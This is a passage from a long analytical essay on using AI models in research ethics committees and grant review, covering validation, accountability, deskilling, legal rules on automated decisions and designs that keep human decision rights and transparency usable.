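| Better than the panel, with unrelated mistakes | 90% | 74% |
| Always right | 100% | 80% |

The middle model agrees with the panel when both are right (0.9 × 0.8) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2). A developer who selected the model with the highest agreement would choose the copy, which is the least accurate of the three. Agreement can show that a model is about as good as a committee, but it cannot identify one that is much better, and Seah's argument needs a better one.

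Developers can partly test a model's judgement by checking whether it recognises studies that nearly everyone now condemns, and whether its verdict changes when they alter something irrelevant, such as the researcher's name. They can also test the factual predictions that feed into the judgement, such as how many participants will report distress. These tests would catch an incompetent model, but they are least informative about contested cases, where a committee without an ethicist would most want help.

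### Finding the right answer or answering for a choice

Seah's first premise assumes that committees exist to make ethical judgements. The philosophers Andrew Moore and Andrew Donnelly argued that they should have the narrower job of checking whether a proposal complies with an established code. Their reasons included practicality, the publicity of a written standard, and the separation of those who set rules from those who apply them. Moore defended the position against critics in *The ‘ethics committee’ job is administrative*. If he is right, a committee's lack of moral expertise matters much less, but the case for software is stronger, because "does this comply with the code?" has a correct answer more often than "is this ethical?" does. Checking compliance with some codes still requires ethical judgement, however. The Common Rule, for example, requires risks to be reasonable in relation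 to benefits.

On a different view, a committee's task is to choose on behalf of people who are not in the room and to answer to them for the choice. Suppose a perfectly accurate model rates two designs for the nurses' study as ethically acceptable. Focus groups with a confidentiality agreement would produce richer data, while individual interviews would carry less risk of gossip. The model's accuracy cannot settle which design to use, so someone still has to choose, and a nurse whose secret gets out can reasonably want a person to explain why the board accepted that risk.

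Human boards do this imperfectly. Participants do not elect the members and rarely meet them, and US rules do not require a board to give reasons for an approval. The argument therefore supports reforming boards as much as it supports keeping software from replacing them.

It also fails if one of the two designs is clearly wrong. In a 2014 defence of moral deference, the philosopher David Enoch argued that when other people bear the risk, insisting on your own weaker judgement puts your moral independence ahead of their safety. This is the best support for Seah's missing premise. If the board knew that a model was much better at recognising unacceptable studies, it would be hard to justify ignoring a warning from it. But that only requires the board to look again, or perhaps to refuse approval until it can answer the objection, not to approve whatever the model approves. Deferring to warnings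 but not to clearances would suit the present state of validation, although it would give researchers more false alarms.

### Abdication of responsibility

Porsdam Mann and colleagues raise a further objection to their own proposal. Delegating ethical judgement to AI, even in part, may look like an abdication of the board's moral responsibility. On this argument, someone must be answerable when a body lets researchers expose people to risk, and a person can answer for a judgement only if they understand and accept the reasons for it. Members who defer because they cannot assess the reasons don't meet that condition, and neither does a model, which nobody can blame or punish, so nobody is left to answer for the decision. Brian Earp raises the same problem in *Ethical Controversy* when he asks who would be responsible if the AI missed something important.

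The step about understanding is the weak one. Boards already rely on statisticians and pharmacologists whose work most members could not check, and the boards remain responsible for choosing a competent adviser and asking sensible questions. They could be responsible for choosing a model in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because the pharmacologist can also lose a job or a reputation over bad advice. In the interview, Seah says he thinks people should speak of relying on AI, as they rely on a tool, rather than trusting it, because trust is a relationship between agents who can hold each other to account.

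If that is right, a board that relies on a model takes on more responsibility than one that consults an expert, because it has nobody to share the responsibility with. Seah leaves legal liability to lawyers and lawmakers. He suggests starting from a published table of when doctors might be liable for using AI, though he admits that it does not fit IRBs neatly. He also asks how often anyone has attributed harm to an IRB's decision. If this almost never happens, boards may have less accountability to lose by deferring to a model than critics of deference assume.

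### Loss of skill

If members gradually lose the habit of independent judgement, as Porsdam Mann and colleagues fear, they may eventually be unable to do without the software. There is some evidence of such a decline in medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations carried out without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Spotting a growth on a screen is also different from weighing a risk to someone's reputation. But endoscopists practise every week, while many board members see only a few files a month, so members may have less skill to begin with.

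Seah answers that the present lack of expertise is already harmful, so committees should defer to the model until they have appointed ethicists. That would be reasonable if the arrangement were temporary. But a university whose committee has a model that reasons well about ethics will find it harder to justify paying for an ethicist, and the stopgap may remove the pressure to find anything better. Institutions could reduce this risk by setting an end date before they start. Members could also stay in practice by deciding a sample of files blind, which is already useful for audits.

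### Algocracy and the duty to explain

Even a skilled and responsible committee may be unable to explain a model's advice to the people it affects. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher called this kind of problem "the threat of algocracy", or rule by algorithm. He modelled his argument on Estlund's discussion of rule by the wise. If some outcomes are better than others, and algorithms are better than people at finding them, there is pressure to let algorithms decide. But the legitimacy of public decisions also depends on whether people can take part in them and understand their basis. Algorithms that people cannot follow make both harder, even when they improve the results.

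Danaher considered two responses. Society could resist by keeping algorithms out of public decisions, but it would lose their benefits. Or it could accommodate them, for instance by having people review the results, but the reviewers may be unable to follow the systems. He thought neither response was likely to succeed without sacrificing other things of value. Language models have since changed the problem by producing reasons that anyone can read. As the Chat-IRB debate has shown, though, those reasons may not match the process that produced the answer.

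The argument is strongest when automation replaces a process that people could understand and influence, but researchers often can't do either with ethics review. Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that IRB deliberations can appear "shrouded in secrecy". A board that used a model and published its reasons might leave researchers better informed than they are now.

Seth Lazar, another philosopher, bases a duty to explain on the nature of power. He argues that justifying power means showing that it serves good ends, that those who hold it exercise it by proper procedures, and that they are the right people to hold it. He also requires publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out for themselves whether the procedures and the power-holders meet these standards. Institutions can satisfy this requirement only if they can explain their decisions,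 including the computational tools they used. An accurate model that cannot be explained would therefore fall short, because outsiders could not tell legitimate use from abuse.

A board could meet Lazar's requirement by explaining who chose the tool, what it may influence, how it performed in tests and why members accepted its advice in a particular case, without accounting for every number inside the model. The board does not meet the requirement if its only explanation is "the model recommended it". Ji adds that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the system, and that researchers should also ask whether the person subject to the decision can question it. A board member's ability to question AREXIS at length does not give the nurses the same opportunity.

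### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

These arguments can suggest that affected people have a right to a human decision, and some laws already give them one in certain settings. In a 2020 article in the *Virginia Law Review*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq doubted that any general justification for such a right exists. Writing about decisions by the state, he examined four possible grounds:

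- *Accuracy.* People make mistakes too, and for some tasks machines make fewer.
- *Participation and reasons.* Human officials often decide without hearing from the person affected or giving a real explanation.
- *Individual treatment.* People also judge by categories and rules of thumb, and a machine may take more of a person's circumstances into account.
- *Harm to others.* Machine decisions may have harmful side effects for society, but so may human ones, and a right to a human decision is a poor way to prevent them.

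Huq preferred a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". This right would address due process, privacy and discrimination through the system's design.

This is a strong reply to anyone who compares a flawed machine with an ideal committee, and the two US studies that Kass and colleagues cite are a reminder that real committees are not ideal. But Huq's alternative depends on knowing what a good machine decision is. In statistics, a predictor is well calibrated if events that it rates as 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. An IRB could apply this test to a forecast of how many participants will drop out, but not to a verdict that the risk to them was reasonable. Huq's argument therefore counts against requiring a person at every step of review. It gives weaker support for letting a machine make the final ethical judgement, since nobody could tell whether the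 machine met Huq's standard.

### Committees with few resources

The comparison with real committees matters most in poorer countries, where the alternative to machine help may be very little review. Keymanthri Moodley, Rohit Malpani and Andreas Reis criticised the Chat-IRB proposal with these countries in mind. *Chat-IRB for LMICs* (2026), a reply by Seah and colleagues, names three of the critics' concerns: the resources such a system demands, the review of research carried out in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), and automation bias. All three critics also worked on WHO's guidance *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), which has a chapter on the risks and benefits of using AI for ethics review. Its concerns about AI-related research in poorer countries include power inequities and "health data colonialism".

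Seah and colleagues answer that these problems are not entirely unique to poorer countries, though they concede that committees there will probably face greater hurdles. They see four possible benefits:

1. Building the model would encourage investment in open research-ethics scholarship centred on these countries, which could also serve as training data.
2. With the help of existing WHO or UNESCO programmes, the model could become a training resource that remained available if international funding for ethics education dried up.
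3. It could provide a "minimal acceptable standard" of review where a committee lacks people, especially when time is short.
4. A national version could act as a first defence against *ethics dumping*, in which researchers take a study to a country with weaker oversight because they could not get approval at home, and *IRB shopping*, in which they look for the most lenient board.

Some review boards need help. *Managing Ethical Challenges to Mental Health Research in Post‐Conflict Settings* reports that missing or dysfunctional boards contribute to inadequate ethical standards in many post-conflict countries. Seralegne, Wangamati and colleagues (2022), in *Composition and capacity of Institutional Review Boards, and challenges experienced by members*, interviewed board members in Addis Ababa, most of whom had trained in research ethics but considered the training basic. Their boards were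 short of staff, time and offices, and had limited expertise in clinical trials, genetics and traditional medicine. A model could help with genetics almost immediately, but it would probably help less with Ethiopian traditional medicine and could not fix the shortage of offices.

More than 30 committees in ten countries already use RHInnO, an African review platform. Francis Kombe, who heads the research-ethics organisation EthiXPERT, told a conference in 2025 that AI had cut reviews on its platform from six months or more to between one and four weeks (iAfrica, 2025). The figure comes from the developer and doesn't measure what reviewers caught, but a six-month delay can also do harm, particularly in an epidemic. Local training data was difficult to get because, according to Science for Africa Foundation's *rewriting ethical review rule book using artificial intelligence*, the team had to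 ask each committee for permission and deal with data-protection policies that varied from country to country.

A model that catches some serious faults protects participants better than no review, provided that nobody mistakes its report for approval. That condition may be hard to meet. A foreign sponsor could present a clean report from a national system as proof of ethical review, which would make ethics dumping easier. The sponsor could also keep revising a protocol until the software no longer flagged any faults.

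Accuracy on general principles would not give the model local standing either. The article on post-conflict research describes calls for in-country review to judge a study by the community's own customs, with lay people taking part. It also urges formal boards not to usurp the informal procedures communities already use to review research. Seah and colleagues call their proposal an opportunity for richer countries to build capacity in poorer ones. If institutions in richer countries also choose the training data and set the minimum standard, they will gain influence over what researchers may do to people elsewhere. The critics' concern about power would then remain even if the model worked well. Much of that concern would be avoided if a local committee controlled the tool and could change its standards and reject its advice.

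### What applicants and the public accept

Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect that researchers, participants and the public might see a board's use of AI as a "disingenuous abrogation of duty". Research on other kinds of decisions suggests that people's reactions depend on the task and on how much the machine does.

In a 2018 experiment, Min Kyung Lee asked people about workplace decisions made by managers or algorithms. They thought the two were equally fair for mechanical tasks such as scheduling shifts, but that algorithms were less fair for tasks that seemed to need human skills, such as hiring. The same year, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies in which people disliked machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war. People disliked this even when the decisions turned out well. Limiting the machine to an advisory role was one of the more promising ways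 to reduce the dislike.

Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich compared decisions made by politicians, by an algorithm, and by both together in a 2020 experiment on European Union policy. Respondents considered the existing political institutions the most democratic. But their ratings of the process and the results were about the same whether politicians decided alone or with an algorithm. They tended to regard decisions by the algorithm alone as illegitimate. This suggests that an IRB might lose little public acceptance by using a software adviser.

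People may object to a machine mainly because of what they assume about it. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found in 2022 that people considered human judges fairer than AI judges, but that the gap shrank when the AI held a hearing or gave a decision that was easier to interpret. The remaining preference for humans seemed to come mainly from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness. If so, evidence that a model is accurate could change some people's minds. Authors' approval of AI reviews at AAAI-26 is consistent with this explanation, although those reviews had no power to reject a paper.

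None of these experiments concerned ethics committees, and most took place before people had much experience of chatbots. An IRB could run a more relevant one by giving prospective participants the same consent form with different accounts of who approved the study: a board alone, a board that had read a model's report, or a model alone. It could then compare how many in each group were willing to enrol.

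Even a clear result would not establish that a board was entitled to defer to a machine. In 2018 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people making forecasts were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its answers, and that the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. The study looked at people using an algorithm, but if people affected by its decisions react the same way, an institution could win their acceptance by giving them a say that changes almost nothing.

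## Decision rights kept by people

A committee, too, may have little real say if its institution promises only that "a human makes the final decision". Hosseini and colleagues argue that humans must always make the final decision in research oversight because the work involves value judgements. That is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't specify who sets the standard, who sorts the files and who can stop the software.

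### Eight rights in one decision

A decision right is a power reserved to a named person or body. A review involves at least eight decision rights, and the Common Rule protects some much better than others.

| Right | What the holder can do | What the Common Rule provides |
|---|---|---|
| Set criteria | Define what counts as a fault and how serious it is | Lists the criteria for approval, but does not cover software settings |
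| Choose the track | Send a study to more or less scrutiny | Defines the tracks, but leaves open who decides that a study is exempt |
| See the file first | Read the submission before any recommendation | Nothing |
| Decide | Approve, require changes or reject | Gives this to the board or, on the expedited track, to a member |
| Veto | Block an approval | Lets the institution's officials block a study that the board approved, but not approve one that it did not |
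| Reopen | Return to a settled case | Lets the board suspend a study that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm |
| Hear appeals | Reconsider when someone objects | Gives researchers a chance to respond to a disapproval, but no separate appeal body |
| Switch off | Stop using the software and still do the work | Nothing |

The usual terms for human oversight are less specific than these eight rights. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) describe three models. People "in command" keep ultimate authority over the system, people "in the loop" take part in its decisions, and people "on the loop" monitor it and step in when necessary. An office could call itself "in the loop" because a member clicks "approve" on every file, regardless of who holds the other seven rights.

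Suppose the board that reviews the nurses' focus groups buys a review system and promises that its members will still cast every final vote. The vendor's default settings define confidentiality as encryption, so the system does not count gossip as a fault. An office manager has set the threshold for sending studies to the full board, and this study meets it. On Monday the members receive the software's report with a link to the protocol, which few of them open, and on Thursday they approve the study unanimously.

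In May the sociologist changes her plan and recruits every nurse from one hospital. The software classifies this as a minor change, and one member approves it in a batch of 20. The other members find out a month later from a list of study numbers, too late to object. One of them wants to look at the study again, but the system reopens a file only when the researcher reports a problem. A participant complains, and the office sends her a reply drafted by the same software. The chair then proposes dropping the system, and learns that the staff who used to handle intake have left.

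The board has cast every vote it promised, but it has lost the other seven rights. Nobody acted in bad faith, and most of these steps would look like reasonable ways to save effort if an office took them one at a time.

### Whether the Common Rule allows a machine determination

Software almost certainly cannot approve a study through full-board or expedited review. Full-board approval needs a majority of the members present, and under the Code of Federal Regulations, the chair picks expedited reviewers "from among members of the IRB". The rule never states that a member must be human, but it requires institutions to list each member's earned degrees and employment, which makes sense only for people.

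Expedited reviewers also keep some control over whether a study stays in expedited review. A study of a type on the expedited list no longer qualifies if the reviewer finds that it involves more than minimal risk. *Expedited Review*, a University of Missouri–Kansas City policy, lets reviewers refer any study to the full board if they think it warrants full review, and requires them to refer any study they would otherwise have disapproved.

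According to Clark University's *Changes to Exempt Determination Process*, the 2017 revision did not specify or restrict who can determine that a study is exempt. On that reading, an institution could let software make many of these determinations without anyone looking at the studies.

*Changes to Common Rule Would Change Exemptions* describes federal regulators' 2015 proposal for a tool that investigators could use to find out whether a study was exempt. One person quoted in it, whose office advises researchers even on exempt studies, worried that investigators would "go off to a website, say, 'I'm exempt,' and then go away". The final rule left the tool out. A summary by the University of New Mexico (2017) lists it among several tools and templates that did not yet exist when regulators proposed relying on them. Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017)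 confirms that the final rule dropped or revised proposals that depended on standards nobody had yet proposed. The omission therefore does not establish that only a person may decide whether a study is exempt.

Official advice is more cautious than the wording. NIH has an online questionnaire about exemption, but warns that it "should not be used as the sole determination", according to Advarra's *NIH Decision Tool Updated to Incorporate Revised Common Rule*. HHS recommends that researchers not decide whether their own studies are exempt, because they have a conflict of interest.

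There is also a firm limit, since some exempt categories require a limited review by a board member. An interview study can be exempt without this review if the recorded answers do not readily identify anyone. If they do, and disclosure could harm the people identified, the study needs the limited review. Software that relied on the sociologist's statement that her recordings were anonymous could therefore mark the focus groups exempt without any member seeing them. If the software detected faces in the recordings, a member would have to review the study. The rule only weakly protects the right to choose the review track, although that choice can determine whether anyone gets to use the other rights.

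### NIH's ban and ARPA-H's pilot

Two US health agencies have taken nearly opposite approaches to language models in grant review. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bans peer reviewers from using generative AI and requires them to certify that they will comply. The ban also covers members of NIH's advisory councils. A reviewer who needs such software for accessibility can get an exception but must tell an NIH official before using it. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) repeated the ban and limited how many applications one investigator may submit. Mondaq's August 2026 summary of federal guidance still describes the ban as current.

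The ban gives reviewers a strong right to see the file first, since they may not receive a model's assessment of it. But it applies only to reviewers and council members. NIH staff can still receive lists of grants flagged by a text-search tool, and that tool affects which projects get money.

NIH is concerned about confidentiality because nobody can guarantee where an online tool sends or stores an application. A model on the agency's own servers would largely avoid that problem. In *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors*, Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026) defend a similar ban at two medical journals and apply it to private models too. They argue that a manuscript could still influence what the model later produces for the reviewer's own work, and that a journal cannot check which model a reviewer used. Both objections are much weaker if the institution supplies the model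 and controls what it retains.

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious biomedical projects, supplies the language models used in its proposal reviews. It expected so many proposals for IGoR, its programme on AI for biomedical research, that it announced a pilot of AI-assisted review for 2026. According to ARPA-H's *Use of AI tools in IGoR proposal reviews*, secure language models "organize, summarize, and surface key information" from solution summaries, the short proposals that applicants submit first, while human experts remain responsible for all evaluation and decisions. ARPA-H's *Use of AI tools in ADVOCATE proposal reviews* states the same policy for a programme on AI for heart care.

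The experts keep the right to decide, but neither announcement includes a commitment that they will read a summary before seeing what the model extracted from it. Deciding which information is "key" is already part of the evaluation. At the end of this stage, ARPA-H either encourages each applicant to submit a full proposal or strongly recommends against it. Discouraged applicants may still submit one, but many will presumably drop out. The model may therefore affect who continues, even though ARPA-H has not formally rejected anyone. ARPA-H could measure this influence by having experts read a random sample of summaries without the model's help and comparing the results.

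UKRI, the main British public funder, has announced a more cautious first step. It will compare what a model would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made. People keep all decision rights during this test, but agreement with past decisions cannot show that a model is better than the panels that made them. UKRI also plans to test letting its own staff reject applications before expert review, so panels can lose the right to see an application even when no AI is involved.

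A similar plan in Estonia has raised the question of appeals. In *Prorektor*, a report by the public broadcaster ERR, Mari Moora, vice-rector for research at the University of Tartu, points out that expert reviewers answer personally for their assessments and risk their reputations. She asks how an applicant could contest a funding decision influenced by a model's output, or check that the agency used its discretion properly. The agency's head replied that the agency has not made any decisions yet. An appeal body hearing such a case would need people who can judge the application afresh, because checking only whether the first panel followed its procedure would leave the model's assessment intact.

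### Laws on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about a person that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

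The EU Court of Justice closed a large gap in this rule in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender could say that its employee made the decision, the agency could say that the lender did, and neither would owe the woman the protections of Article 22.

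By the same reasoning, a vendor whose score a committee nearly always follows could be making the decision. But Article 22 covers decisions based on data about a person, which fits a score for a grant applicant's track record fairly well and a score for a protocol's risks much less clearly. Article 22 remains law, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it so that a company could automate a contract decision even if a person could have made it. That proposal was separate from the AI changes the EU adopted in 2026.

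The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new provisions took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. An official who signs everything would presumably not count. But the Act also allows more automated decisions than the old law did, as long as the organisation offers safeguards, including human intervention on request. The main restriction now concerns sensitive data such as health records.

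Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These provisions come closest to protecting the right to switch a system off, but that right is of little use to an office that can no longer work without the software.

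The oversight duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The listed uses include decisions on public benefits, job applications, university admissions and credit. They do not include research ethics review or grant review, so Article 14 offers committees a useful model but probably no legal protection. Even for listed uses, software that only prepares an assessment can fall outside the high-risk category unless it profiles people. This is weaker than the approach in SCHUFA, where the preparatory score counted as the decision.

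California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is narrower and much more specific. It bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent professional may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The law covers algorithms and other software as well as AI, so an insurer cannot avoid it by calling its system simple sorting technology. It seems to rule out denials signed in batches, like those ProPublica reported at Cigna, at least for insurers that California regulates. Many large employers fund their own health plans, which state insurance law mostly doesn't cover.

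### Designs that keep a right usable

A legal right has little effect if people have no time or reason to use it. Review offices can arrange the work so that people are more likely to have both.

*Judging before seeing the output.* This design protects the right to see the file first, and it has the most direct evidence. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making users think before accepting AI advice, including having them decide first. Together these reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations, but users liked the most effective designs least. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested the order of work with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so deciding first made them more independent but not necessarily more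 accurate. They did not take longer overall.

Charvi Rastogi and colleagues reported in 2022 that more time helped people move away from an AI's wrong suggestion, which is a reason to set a minimum reading time for committee members. But a timer can show only that a file was open, so an office could ask members for something only a reader would know, such as which page of the protocol worries them most.

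*Random full reviews of cleared files.* Suppose software clears 500 studies in a year, ten of which have a serious fault. If members fully review a random 50 and notice every fault, they still have about a 35% chance of finding none of the ten. After a clean sample of 50, the true rate of faulty files could still be as high as about 6%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take a clean sample of roughly 300. A small office therefore has to pool its results over several years or with other offices that use the same software. Oversampling files just below the threshold would find more faults for the same effort, but the office would still need some purely random checks to catch faults that the software scores as very unlikely.

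*Planted faulty files.* People often miss things they rarely see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for target objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Wolfe's group later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people miss fewer rare targets. Airports use a related method, adding fake weapons to the scanner images of real bags.

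Reading a protocol is very different from scanning a bag, but serious faults in protocols are also rare. An office could occasionally give a member an archived protocol with a fault added, tell the member right after the review, and make sure that no decision letter goes out. With twenty such files, a catch rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank individual members but good enough to reveal a board that catches almost nothing.

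The Polish clerks had to justify only their departures from the software, which made agreement the easier choice. Requiring reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for overriding it removes that incentive. In a flight-simulation experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to account for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. Committee members may paste the same sentence into every file or have a model write it. Asking for a fact that the software's report does not mention would make that harder.

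*Rejection reserved for people.* Both SB 1120 and the expedited track require more human involvement in rejections than in approvals. This suits insurance, where a wrong denial harms the patient. In ethics review, a wrong rejection harms the researcher, but a wrong approval can harm participants. If a board reserves only rejections for people, software could approve a dangerous study without anyone's agreement. A board that wants to protect participants should also reserve approvals for people and let the software only return incomplete files.

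To keep the right to switch off the software, an office also needs to practice working without it, for example by processing one week's submissions that way each year. If it can't do this, it has already lost the right, and it is better to find that out before the vendor raises its price.

### Thirty files in three hours

All of these designs take up reviewers' time. A board with 30 files to settle in a three-hour meeting would have six minutes for each. At about 240 words a minute, a person can read roughly 1,400 words in that time, or a few pages of a protocol. The reviews GPT-5 wrote in the study by Fichtl and colleagues were about 3,400 words long, and reading one that length would take about 14 minutes. Members usually read before the meeting as well, but that time is also limited.

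Now the board decides to read three random files in full, at 30 minutes each, and to spend a minute writing reasons for each of the other 27. That takes 117 of the 180 minutes. The remaining 63 minutes leave two minutes and 20 seconds for each of those 27 files, so most studies get less attention than they did before the board adopted its safeguards.

The board could instead give 24 routine files three minutes each, which would leave 18 minutes for each of the six hardest. This may well be the best use of the meeting. But whoever picks the six decides how much time each file gets, so the board should pick them itself or at least test the selection with random checks.

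A minimum reading time works only if the board also controls the length of its agenda. At 20 minutes per file, a three-hour meeting has room for nine files, and 30 files would take ten hours. If the board accepts only nine, a visible queue builds up, and the institution can decide whether to pay for more reviewers or accept the wait. Accepting all 30 would hide the shortage of reviewers, because members would spend less time on each file.

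Zhu and colleagues offer a model for dividing limited oversight. A person splits their effort between a checkpoint on one task and general supervision of the whole process. The best share for the checkpoint is

(1 / *A*) × ln(*B* × *A* / *Z*)

where *B* is the burden of handling the model's outputs on that task if nobody checks them there, and *A* and *Z* are the productivity of effort at the checkpoint and in general supervision. If *A* and *Z* are both 3 and *B* is 6, the checkpoint should get about 60% of the effort. If *B* falls to 3, it should get 37%, and at 1 it should get nothing. Their experiment on AI-run research projects did not measure these quantities, and the formula depends on the equations they chose. Still, it supports a reasonable policy for an IRB, which is to spend members' time where unchecked output would cause the most trouble.

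### Delay, lost accuracy and inconsistency

Even small additions to the work can cause long delays in a busy office. The single-desk queue described earlier can handle 100 files a month and receives 96, and a file spends an average of seven and a half days in the system. If a new safeguard adds six minutes to a five-hour review, capacity falls to about 98 files and the average time rises to about 15 days. Kandikatla and Radeljić accept that human checks cause delays, and recommend matching them to the level of risk. This is sensible as long as software alone does not determine the risk level.

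People also override correct advice. Suppose a tool gives the right recommendation for 90 of 100 files, and reviewers overturn 10% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones. They introduce nine errors and correct four, so accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. To keep accuracy at 90%, they would have to be nine times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one, and this ratio rises as the tool improves.

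In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better.

Recent models may make this disadvantage larger. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports a preprint by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University, who run a service that pays academics to review draft papers. They compared 134 of its human reviews with reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus. Three former journal editors judged ten of these pairs, chosen at random, and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. The sample is small, and the editors compared the quality of the reviews rather than the decisions that followed from them. King and Worthington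 suggest that some journals could stop routinely using human reviews and have an editor decide from the paper, an AI review produced with the journal's official prompt, and the author's reply.

Under that plan, the editor would keep the right to decide. The journal would set some of the criteria by writing the prompt, and the company that trained the model would set the rest. King himself asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be "deciding what's good science".

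Overrides that lower total accuracy can still be worth accepting in ethics review. In the example above, suppose the nine new errors are harmless studies sent to the full board, and the four corrected errors are dangerous studies that the tool had cleared. If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary full review, the overrides prevent far more harm than they cause. But if the reviewers' nine errors are also wrong clearances, the overrides increase both the number of errors and the harm. An office therefore needs to record whether each override cleared a study or sent it to the full board, as well as how many overrides there were.

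Members may still be inconsistent. If one member sends the full board 10% of the files cleared by the software and another sends 2%, the nurses' protection depends partly on who is on duty that week. A board can measure this by assigning files to members at random and comparing their referral rates. It should not push everyone towards the average, because the member who refers more studies may be noticing real problems that others miss. The board would have to look at what happened to the extra referrals before deciding which member to imitate.

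## Transparency towards applicants, participants and the public

A board could keep all eight decision rights without its applicants knowing, because they only fill in a form, wait and receive a letter. The usual remedy is "transparency", but people use that word for four different things, and an office can provide one while withholding the others.

| Kind | What it contains | Who needs it most | What it lets them do |
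|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Whether software took part, and at which stages | Applicants and participants | Object to the handling of their data, or ask for a review without the software |
| Reasons | Why the board decided as it did | The applicant | Revise the study, correct a mistake or appeal |
| Records | What the software produced, what people did, and in what order | Auditors, regulators and appeal bodies | Check that the disclosure and the reasons are true |
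| Performance | How often the tool is right, and about which kinds of fault | The institution, other boards and the public | Judge whether the board should use the tool at all |

A rejected applicant receives a letter and can dispute it. When a board wrongly approves a study, the participants are at risk but rarely know there is a decision to question. The Common Rule's list of what researchers must tell participants about a study does not include how the board reviewed it.

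### One rejected protocol

Suppose a board rejects a sociologist's proposal for focus groups with nurses because she now plans to recruit from a single hospital, where the nurses might recognise one another. The software's preliminary report had recommended approval if she encrypted her recordings. The report did not cover the risk of recognition, which a nurse on the board raised at the meeting.

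If the university tells the sociologist only that "AI tools assisted in this review", she can do nothing with that information and may blame the software for a rejection it advised against. If it gives her only a vague reason, such as "inadequate protection of confidentiality", she will probably encrypt the recordings, resubmit and be rejected again. Boards gave poor reasons long before they had software. Fukataki and colleagues report that review comments from some Japanese boards can be as short as "no issues".

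A useful notice reaches her before she submits, while she can still object. It might read:

> The IRB office uses [model and version], on the university's own servers, to check for missing documents and write a preliminary report for board members. The vendor cannot see or keep your files. Members record a first opinion before they open the report, and they vote on every full-board study. We will send you the report with our decision. You can write to [named person] to ask for a review without the report or to correct a mistake in it. Our test results are at [page].

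*AI in Peer Review*, by Dase, Colin-Arce and colleagues, describes a proposal called Auditable Hybrid Review, in which journal reviewers would disclose which tasks and content an AI tool had handled.

The decision letter then has to give reasons that she can act on:

> The board rejected the study by six votes to one. All participants would come from one hospital, so nurses in a focus group would probably recognise one another, and someone could lose a job if word of past drug misuse got out. A confidentiality agreement does not remove this risk, because you could not enforce it. The board would consider individual interviews, or groups drawn from several hospitals. Encrypting the recordings would be sensible but would not change the decision. You may respond in person or in writing.

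Software could draft this letter, and Seah hopes that Chat-IRB would help boards explain their decisions. But the draft might contain a well-worded reason that no member had in mind, so someone who attended the meeting has to check it.

The Common Rule already requires minutes that show who attended, how many voted each way, the basis for rejecting a study or requiring changes, and a summary of any disputed issues. It does not mention software, so the office would have to add that part itself:

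| Log field | Entry |
|---|---|
| File | Protocol version 2, received 4 May |
| Software | Model, version, instructions and the policies it retrieved |
| Report, saved 10 May | Recommends approval if the researcher encrypts recordings; does not mention recognition among participants |
| First opinions, before members opened the report | Six for approval with changes, one for rejection |
| Opinions after reading it | No change |
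| Meeting, 14 May | A member described how staff at the hospital know one another |
| Final vote | Six for rejection, one for approval with changes |
| What the board changed | Rejected instead of approving; added the risk of recognition; kept encryption as advice only |
| Letter | Software drafted it; the chair rewrote the reasons |

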